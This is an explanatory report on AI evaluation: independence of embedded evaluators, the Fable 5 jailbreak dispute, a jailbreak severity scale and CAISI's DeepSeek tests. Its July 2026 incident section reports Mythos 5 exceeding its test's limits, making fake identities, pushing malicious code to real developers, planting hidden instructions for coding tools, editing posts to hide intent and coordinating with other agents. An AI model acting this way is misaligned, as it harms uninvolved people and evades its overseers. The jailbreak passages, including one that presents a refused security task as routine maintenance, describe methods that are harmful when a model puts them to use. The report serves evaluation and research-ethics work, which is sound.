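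According to a UK government factsheet, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. In two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems and published a report on the main trends. These trends show where the field is heading but don't help someone decide whether to trust a particular product. The institute can also publish findings about a named model, as it did with Mythos 5 after the July incident.

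Private and non-profit evaluators work by agreement with the developer, and a few now work inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control, during training, in evaluations and in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

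In these two projects, Apollo and Transluce have access to models and records that no customer can see, but they mainly ask whether a model misbehaves on its own or whether the company would notice if it did. A red-teamer with a jailbreak asks whether a malicious user can make the model misbehave, and a good result on one question doesn't answer the other.

The pilot also falls short of the "employee level" access for outside evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The terms announced in November appear much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not fulfil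 the pledge.

The terms on publication look better. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces that Apollo will issue public reports and that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Permission to explain these matters a great deal because, if evaluators can't tell the public that a company refused them a model or a set of records, readers may mistake a narrow test for a thorough one.

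### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes, for example, a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR and Transluce were among the first to use it.

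Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions are too weak. The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses people who have just left the company, have recently finished consulting for it, or are waiting for an offer. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, in which one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist's answer of "No" for simultaneous employment was accurate but not very informative.

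The rule on control has a similar gap because it covers the company under test but not its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or that the investment has affected Goodfire's judgment.

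Longer look-back periods and stricter ownership rules would close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even with no money at stake, and disclosure does not remove that reason. Because the developer decides who gets access, a standard for evaluators can do little about this unless developers also accept limits.

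An open letter from the forum, published in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to do that. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for:

- evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings
- several evaluation organisations at each company, free to explain where they disagree
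- public release of findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for their services. That interest is a reason to read the letter with some care, though its limits on business ties and pay would also restrict those organisations.

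### The case for and against invited testing

Security is the best reason to keep some models away from most testers. Public testing of a version of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards would defeat the purpose of restricting it, because the model is as useful to a criminal as to a researcher, and somebody could steal or misuse any additional account.

A developer can also give invited testers access that no customer has, letting them test versions of a model without safeguards and showing them how the company monitors its own use of it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access because models can distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour, which makes replies alone less trustworthy. A small group with such access may learn more about an internal model than thousands of people sending prompts to a public one.

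The main objection is that the developer decides who tests what. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way for its member firms to confirm safety claims and add expertise and independence "where appropriate". In a voluntary system, the firms decide when that is. A developer could choose friendly evaluators, or give a tough one a narrow question and too little time. Outsiders would struggle to notice either, because they rarely know who applied or what the developer refused.

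Confidentiality makes the results of private tests hard to assess. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Without knowing how those hours were divided between the two models, what kinds of attack were tried and which ones nearly succeeded, a reader cannot apply even the simple statistical limits that work for a published test. There are good reasons to keep working jailbreaks secret, but those reasons don't apply to the number of attempts or the access the testers had.

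The system also depends on very few institutions. After the July incident, the UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to improve its security. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its work. Meanwhile, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. The institute may have tested those models before the pause, but if it had not, few other bodies could have done the same work.

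### Proposals for wider or mandatory access

One response is to take the decision away from developers by requiring audits. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An audit requirement prevents developers from refusing all outside scrutiny, but auditors may not attack the models, because they can check whether a company follows its own safety rules by reading records and interviewing staff. To close the gap between public and hidden models, an audit would also have to cover models the company uses only internally.

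Anthropic wants the rules for government involvement in releases written into strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. That would help evaluators compare models across companies, since a voluntary promise by one company gives them no access to its rivals' models.

Funding is a separate problem because philanthropists have paid for much of the work so far, and their support is unpredictable and too small. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, frontier companies would pay into a common assessment fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to start it. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing all its income. But it would still depend on the industry as a whole, and unless someone outside the industry controlled the grants, it might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed every contributor.

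Regulators also have to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office asked experts for advice on evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Strict rules on security and expertise would protect dangerous models, but small university teams might not be able to meet them. Requiring strict independence would exclude some of the people who know the systems best, because many evaluators have worked for the developers or hope to. Applying both sets of rules could leave Europe with even fewer testers than it has now. The forum's letter therefore treats embedded evaluators as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, who would still do most of their work on public models.

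## Is it fair to test and report only one company's model?

It is fair to test one company's model and report the results, but not to conclude from that test alone that the model is more dangerous than its competitors'. This mistake, or something close to it, had large consequences in June 2026. Amazon tested three models from one developer, and the US government then placed export controls on two of that developer's models.

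### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of the restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. When Fable 5 refused to look for security problems, they got similar information by presenting the task as routine maintenance. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

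Herrera and Nolan (2026) give the fullest account of how the finding reached the White House in *The week that changed AI*. People familiar with Amazon told them that the company promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did that day. According to the same sources, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

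Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

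Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said CAISI and the National Security Agency told the company its first changes were not good enough. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### The government's reasons

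*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the government's case, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out on X. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He considers any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious. An official told Axios that the government acted against only one company because no other model met the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model that did would also have to go through the administration.

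This reasoning can hold even if Anthropic's safeguards are not unusually weak, because if its model is more dangerous than anything a competitor sells, a small flaw in its safeguards may matter more than a large one elsewhere. Officials also had concerns beyond Amazon's test. Outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April, and the White House reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had access too. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

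The argument is sound only if the jailbreak reached abilities that other models lack, and the public evidence suggests that it didn't. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. Stamos thinks only the restricted Mythos models could turn a demonstration like Amazon's into a fully autonomous attack. A US official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests, but gave no results.

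### How other models did on the same task

Anthropic later tested eight other models on the exploit demonstration and reports that all eight could produce it. Five were its own: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and three versions of Opus. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

This result undercuts the claim that Amazon had exposed something unique to Fable 5, but the test was small. It covered one vulnerability, and only three of the eight models came from other companies. Anthropic chose the models and ran the comparison itself, and it did not report how many tries each model needed. The task was easy enough for every model to pass, so the test cannot rank them. It shows that Amazon's demonstration was poor evidence of exceptional ability, but not whether a better jailbreak would unlock more.

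The security practitioners' open letter, organised by Stamos, supports Anthropic's account. It named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi as able to do similar work, and asked the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, counted about 100 signatories on 15 June, including people from Nvidia, Adobe and Google, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later put the number at nearly 150. However, Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatories could speak from experience about other models but not about Amazon's findings.

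### What a test of one maker's models can't show

All three models in Amazon's report came from Anthropic. Such a test can reveal differences between Anthropic's models, for example that one refuses a request that another accepts. But it provides no evidence about the success rate on other companies' models, so it can't show whether the danger was limited to Anthropic's models.

Amazon may not have made this error. If Herrera and Nolan's sources are right, Jassy told Bessent that the problem extended to other companies, and the focus narrowed to one developer afterwards. The order applied to only one developer. CyberScoop pointed out that the Commerce Department did not restrict Daybreak, an OpenAI product that also finds and patches vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some frontier models may need export restrictions, objected that such decisions require "clear rules and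 consistent standards".

How many other models a tester needs to include depends on what the tester wants to claim.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| This model has this flaw | None |
| This company's safeguards are worse than its competitors' | The same test, with the same effort, on competitors' models |
| The jailbreak gives attackers something new | The same task on weaker models and with ordinary tools |
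| Restricting this model would make people safer | Every substitute that attackers could still use after the restriction |

Amazon's report could support the first claim. The government needed the last two.

### Should testers have to examine everyone?

Many testers would reply that they have no duty to examine the whole industry. They may lack the money, or permission from each developer, and a known flaw stays open while they arrange more tests. This is a good reason to report a flaw to its developer immediately, without testing other models, but a weaker reason to ask a government to act without those tests. Once a team has a working test, running it on a few more models usually takes little work compared with devising it. Amazon was also better placed than most to make comparisons, since its cloud service, Bedrock, sells models from many developers.

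The danger a model poses depends on how easily attackers can jailbreak it as well as how capable it is, so the most capable model does not necessarily deserve the most scrutiny. Suppose 1% of attackers can jailbreak model A, and each gains 50 units of harmful ability, while 50% can jailbreak model B, and each gains 1 unit. The expected gain per attacker is 0.5 units for both models (0.01 × 50 and 0.5 × 1), so testing only model A, the more capable one, would miss half of the danger.

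Focusing on the strongest model can also mislead the public about which products are well guarded. In July, FAR.AI's testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply but did not break Fable 5, which by then had its new classifier. Someone who had read only the June headlines might have expected the opposite. Doing well in one comparison also doesn't guarantee that a model is secure. FAR.AI's testers did not break GPT-5.6 Sol either, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

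Capability is a reasonable basis for deciding which model to test first. The government can also point out that its capability threshold later affected OpenAI too. By early July, according to Axios, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 on hold and was in daily technical talks about its release. If officials had published the threshold in June, along with the tests that showed which models exceeded it, it would have been much harder to accuse them of unfairness.

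### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic were arguing about how serious the jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it. In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that have access to Mythos. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the total of its scores on four axes.

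| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work separates knowing the technique from a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
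| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could greatly help an expert hacker and still require an expert prompter to make it work.

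If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, because no quick fix exists or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in a widely used logging tool. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as severe, because the attacker could have broken into systems all over the world. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would score CJS-0. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains no capability and the scoring stops there.

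Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. A CVSS base score describes the damage a flaw can do to a vulnerable computer, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10. The new scale instead rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, an advantage that shrinks as other tools gain the same capabilities.

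Nobody can score a jailbreak by testing a single model, because the first axis requires a comparison with other models and tools. The choice of comparison can determine the score. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's exploit demonstration would score zero, because eight other models could match it. The score might have been higher if the only alternatives had been conventional scanners.

The scale also does not fit well with government officials' fear that a way around Fable 5's safeguards might lead to Mythos's full abilities. Capability gain measures what a jailbreak has achieved so far, not what a determined attacker could build on it. Reviewers can raise the level for jailbreaks that combine with others, but it is unclear from the draft whether they can do so after the scoring has stopped at zero.

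### Objections to the scale

Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it was accused. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and the draft makes that argument decisive. Most of the named partners also develop or sell AI models and would benefit from a scale that excuses common flaws. None of this makes the criteria wrong. Anyone can read and criticise them, and the rule against lowering a score makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding. The larger problem is that a developer that picks the comparison models and also decides how serious its own flaw is has two opportunities to be lenient.

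One remedy is to give that job to someone else. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to set up a permanent process for collecting reports of jailbreaks, assessing their severity and deciding on a proportionate response. After June, some developers might not regard the government as neutral either. An outside panel could publish its comparison set with each score so that others could check it.

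The more fundamental objection is that every developer could excuse a flaw by pointing to the others. If three companies' models all give the same dangerous help when jailbroken, each company can say that attackers gain nothing from its model because they can get that help from the other two. All three jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers would lose the help if all three companies fixed their models. The scale measures the effect of one model at a time, so it misses harm that the models cause together.

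Scorers could reduce this problem by making two comparisons, one using every tool now available, as the draft does, and one using only tools that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models and published exploit code. If the tools that can't be withdrawn can do the job, fixing a closed model achieves little. If only closed models can do it, the companies share the problem and should fix it together. Kimi K2.7 was therefore the most informative of the eight models in the Fable 5 case, because a US order could not take it away from foreign attackers.

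A low score is also a better argument against banning a model than against fixing it. Anthropic insisted that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, but still trained the new classifier, which blocks the technique almost every time. Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour therefore looks too strong. Moussouris had also predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. This was at least partly right, since Anthropic admits that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold defenders back.

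### When the tester has a stake in the result

Amazon had conflicting interests in the case. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It was also selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers, which gave it an ordinary reason to check the model for flaws. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic through its Nova models, which its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes as offering "frontier intelligence". When the government shuts down Anthropic's best product, an investor loses money, but a competitor may gain customers.

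Amazon has said little that would help outsiders judge its motives. During the dispute, a spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. This suggests that officials approached Amazon, whereas Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised the matter. When Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards. She did not explain why Amazon had tested the model in its first days or whom it had told first, both of which Kahn had described as unclear on 15 June. The later claim that Amazon promptly told Anthropic is plausible, but it comes from unnamed people on Amazon's side.

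A tester's motive would matter less if outsiders could check the work. But Amazon's report was private, and the only independent expert known to have read it, Moussouris, got it from Anthropic, which had its own reasons for choosing her. Administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether her description of the report was accurate. Publishing the list of models, the tasks and the success rates, without the prompts, would have let other people judge the finding. A tester that also makes models can run the same test on its own models. If Amazon had published results for Nova beside those for Fable 5, people would have had much less reason to suspect it of singling out a competitor.

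The same concern applies to the other companies, at least five, that called officials. Axios does not name them, so readers cannot tell how many compete with Anthropic or whether any had tested Fable 5 themselves.

Vendors have a different conflict of interest, because the customer usually picks the target and pays for the test. Amazon hired the security company Alice to red-team Nova Premier before its release, and Alice's website says the results "positioned Nova as safer than its competitors". That may be true, but a vendor is unlikely to advertise a test in which its customer came last. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know who chose the competitors, whether all the models faced the same attacks with the same effort, and whether the customer could have blocked publication of an unfavourable result.

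Governments can also have a stake. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, and Anthropic was challenging part of that decision in court. Warner asked whether hostility to the company had influenced the export controls, and Sacks denied any connection. The public record can't settle the question, which is another reason to set the standard before anyone knows which company will fail it.

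### Choosing models by country

The US government also selects models for testing by nationality. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models from China, and the department's CAISI published a study of DeepSeek that September. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) alongside four from the United States: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

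With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in agents' tasks, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on US frontier models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so it had not picked the weakest one to make its case.

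This is a fairer design than testing DeepSeek alone, because it shows that other models can resist the same attack. The 86-percentage-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, but it does not show that DeepSeek's models are weak because they are Chinese. DeepSeek releases its weights openly, while three of the four US models are closed, and open-weight models are often easier to break. The most useful comparison is therefore with gpt-oss, the only open-weight US model in the set. Testing open-weight models from a third country, such as Mistral's from France, would help separate the effect of nationality from that of one company's safety training.

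CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but less capable than the leading US models. A capability ranking does not measure how well a model's safeguards work, so it is not evidence for or against the DeepSeek result.

These studies matter more because of the politics around Chinese AI. Lutnick, who later signed the Fable 5 order, presented the DeepSeek study as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. In July 2026 Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Lutnick with concerns about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models, and Moussouris has since mentioned a US ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies. A government has legitimate reasons to scrutinize a rival country's software, including worries about espionage and censorship that are unrelated to jailbreaks.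 But an agency choosing a model that resists misuse needs the same information about American products, and it would not have learned about Grok 4.5's weak safeguards from a study that tested only Chinese models.

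## When does a test put people at risk who did not agree to it?

A test can harm outsiders when the model under attack can reach them or their data, so the risk depends on what the model is connected to as well as on the model itself. Suppose the publisher's chatbot runs on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Testers could attack that model in at least four settings.

| Setting | Who could suffer without having agreed | How |
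|---|---|---|
| Copy on the tester's own computer, offline | Almost nobody | The replies stay on the machine unless the tester shares them |
| Paid interface | A few people | Heavy traffic may slow the service for others, and the host's staff may have to read flagged replies |
| Live chatbot connected to readers' orders and addresses | The chatbot's users | A successful attack may expose or change their records |
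| Agent that can browse the internet and send email | Anyone the agent can contact | The agent may act on strangers before the tester notices |

The same jailbreak may work in all four settings. On the tester's computer, it produces text the tester can delete, but an agent may email that text to a stranger. A local copy is safe only while it stays disconnected. If the tester gives it a browser and an email account, it belongs in the last row.

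Permission from the publisher would not remove the risk, because a company can't consent on its readers' behalf.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a government test of Claude Mythos 5 led to an attack on people who had no part in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could hack, not whether their safeguards would hold. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. The institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

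Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), the model first tried methods within the rules. When those failed, it detected that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then looked for a project from which that machine might download software, and chose one that belonged to developers unconnected to the test.

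Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. It also sent people files through a transfer service and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. That finding also does not count the time and trust the maintainer lost to a test they had never heard of.

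The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm only on the 28th, when data left a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but they had no live monitoring of the runs. One agent had left messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This also damaged the experiment, because the runs were no longer independent.

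Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", while the institute accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled it. Both explanations can be true. The faulty instructions made the task very hard, but in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said Fable 5's normal safeguards would have flagged the behaviour at once. If so, the same underlying model would have been a much less dangerous target in its public form.

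### What the replays found

The institute later replayed the incident without putting anyone at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary that the model relied on to remember its progress. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator with no internet access then responded to everything the model did.

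Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. The team then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. The team acknowledges that an instruction from the user might work better than one in the summary.

A warning seems to work best before the model has committed itself to a plan. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's own replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. The institute's replays started just before the malicious submission, when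 the plan was already well advanced, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's.

Testers therefore can't count on persuading an agent to stop an attack that has already started, so they need a way to cut its connections. AISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

### Principles from computer-security research

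Computer-security researchers have dealt with similar problems for years. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the principles behind US rules on human research to computer and network research. Under its guidance, researchers should consider everyone a study could affect, including people who never take part.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which usually requires their informed consent. The people an AI test can put at risk include users whose data the system holds and strangers whom an agent might contact. Users do not consent to an experiment by accepting a chatbot's terms of service. Researchers testing whether an agent will deceive people can recruit volunteers to play the victims or use simulated victims.

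A 2021 case shows why consent matters even when a test does no technical damage. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on humans, but the maintainers disagreed. A senior Linux developer moved to block contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

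Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits, reducing the harms, and preparing to deal with any that occur. AI tests need particular care because researchers repeat them so often, and a risk that looks tolerable in one run can become nearly certain over a whole study. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of 35 runs. If that were its true rate and the runs were independent, a project of 100 runs would have a 94% chance of at least one such incident (1 − (34/35)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94). However, a single observed case is not enough to estimate the rate reliably.

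Justice concerns who bears the burden and who benefits. In July, open-source developers bore the burden, while the knowledge went mainly to a government and two AI companies, although publication spread it more widely. Justice also counts against attacking a mental-health chatbot, for example, merely because it is poorly guarded and easy to reach, since its users may have more to lose than most people.

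Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to check the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results. After the incident, the institute did fairly well at being open and answering for the results. It told GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The institute also helped to remove what the agents had left behind and published an account within about a week.

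USENIX Security, one of the field's main conferences, has required authors to discuss ethics in every paper since its 2025 edition. It asks authors to identify the people their work affects and to justify both doing the research and publishing it. Its guidelines give special attention to experiments on live systems without consent and to the research team's wellbeing. A jailbreak paper that says only that its findings will help defenders would not meet these guidelines. It should also say whom the experiment could have harmed and why the authors did not use a safer target.

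### Rules of engagement

Companies and agencies that invite security testing usually turn these principles into specific duties. Disclose.io's model terms and the template that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for federal departments cover much the same ground. A researcher who follows such rules may also qualify for a safe harbor. For AI targets, the main duties work as follows:

- Use only your own accounts. To find out whether one user can extract another's conversations, a tester opens two accounts and attacks the second from the first.
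- Leave other people's data alone. The tester puts an invented record in the second account and tries to extract that.
- Do not disrupt the service. Scripts need a limit on how fast they send requests, and so do agents, which can generate heavy traffic without further instructions.
- Stop once you have shown the flaw, or as soon as real personal data appears by accident.

The last duty is hard to reconcile with the usual methods of AI research. One success proves that a database leaks, but a team that wants an attack success rate may need hundreds of attempts. The best compromise is to demonstrate the flaw once on the live product and measure the success rate on a separate copy with invented data. If the developer will not provide a copy, the team may have to publish without a rate.

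These rules also depend on the tester deciding each action. In July the agents opened accounts and contacted strangers on their own, and nobody had told them not to use social engineering. AISI says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Because an agent may not follow written rules, a tester who uses one has to enforce them through the agent's permissions and network connections.

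### Harm to testers, and outputs that are illegal to produce

Testing a model offline protects outsiders, but not the red-teamers who read its replies. They may spend hours on descriptions of abuse, torture or suicide, and unlike content moderators, they have to write as the abuser to elicit them. Pendse and colleagues (2025) compare this work with that of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and argue that red-teamers' mental health is a matter of workplace safety. Gig workers are especially at risk if they lose pay for refusing a task.

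Researchers can reduce the harm by choosing milder requests that test the same safeguard, letting software sort replies first and, as Franco did, cutting replies short once they have clearly become harmful. Human readers are still needed because automated judges make too many mistakes. They need regular breaks, access to support and the right to decline a topic without penalty.

Some outputs, most clearly sexual images of children, are illegal to produce even offline and with the developer's permission. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a law that would let approved developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. Researchers without this approval have to study the problem indirectly, for example by asking whether the developer removed abusive material from the training data.

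### The least exposed target that can answer the question

The principle of beneficence suggests, as a working rule, that researchers should choose the least exposed target that lets them answer their research question. If they could learn as much from an offline copy as from a live service, attacking the live service would only add risk. A target is more exposed if it can reach more people who have not agreed to the test, if it could hurt them more seriously, or if the tester would struggle to stop it or undo the damage.

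The research question determines how far down the table of settings a tester needs to go. A local copy of the model is enough to study refusal training, and a paid interface is enough to study classifiers. Testing whether a chatbot keeps each user's data separate requires the product itself or a faithful copy of it. Researchers can start with a simulated internet to test whether an agent will attack third parties.

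By this rule, the July target was more exposed than it needed to be. The models needed internet access to download tools, but they could have done that without being free to open accounts and write to strangers. A store of approved tools would probably have been enough. The institute also wanted to match the freedom of a human attacker, but it could have used simulated people instead of real ones. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access each time. UK AISI tightened its network controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its tests.

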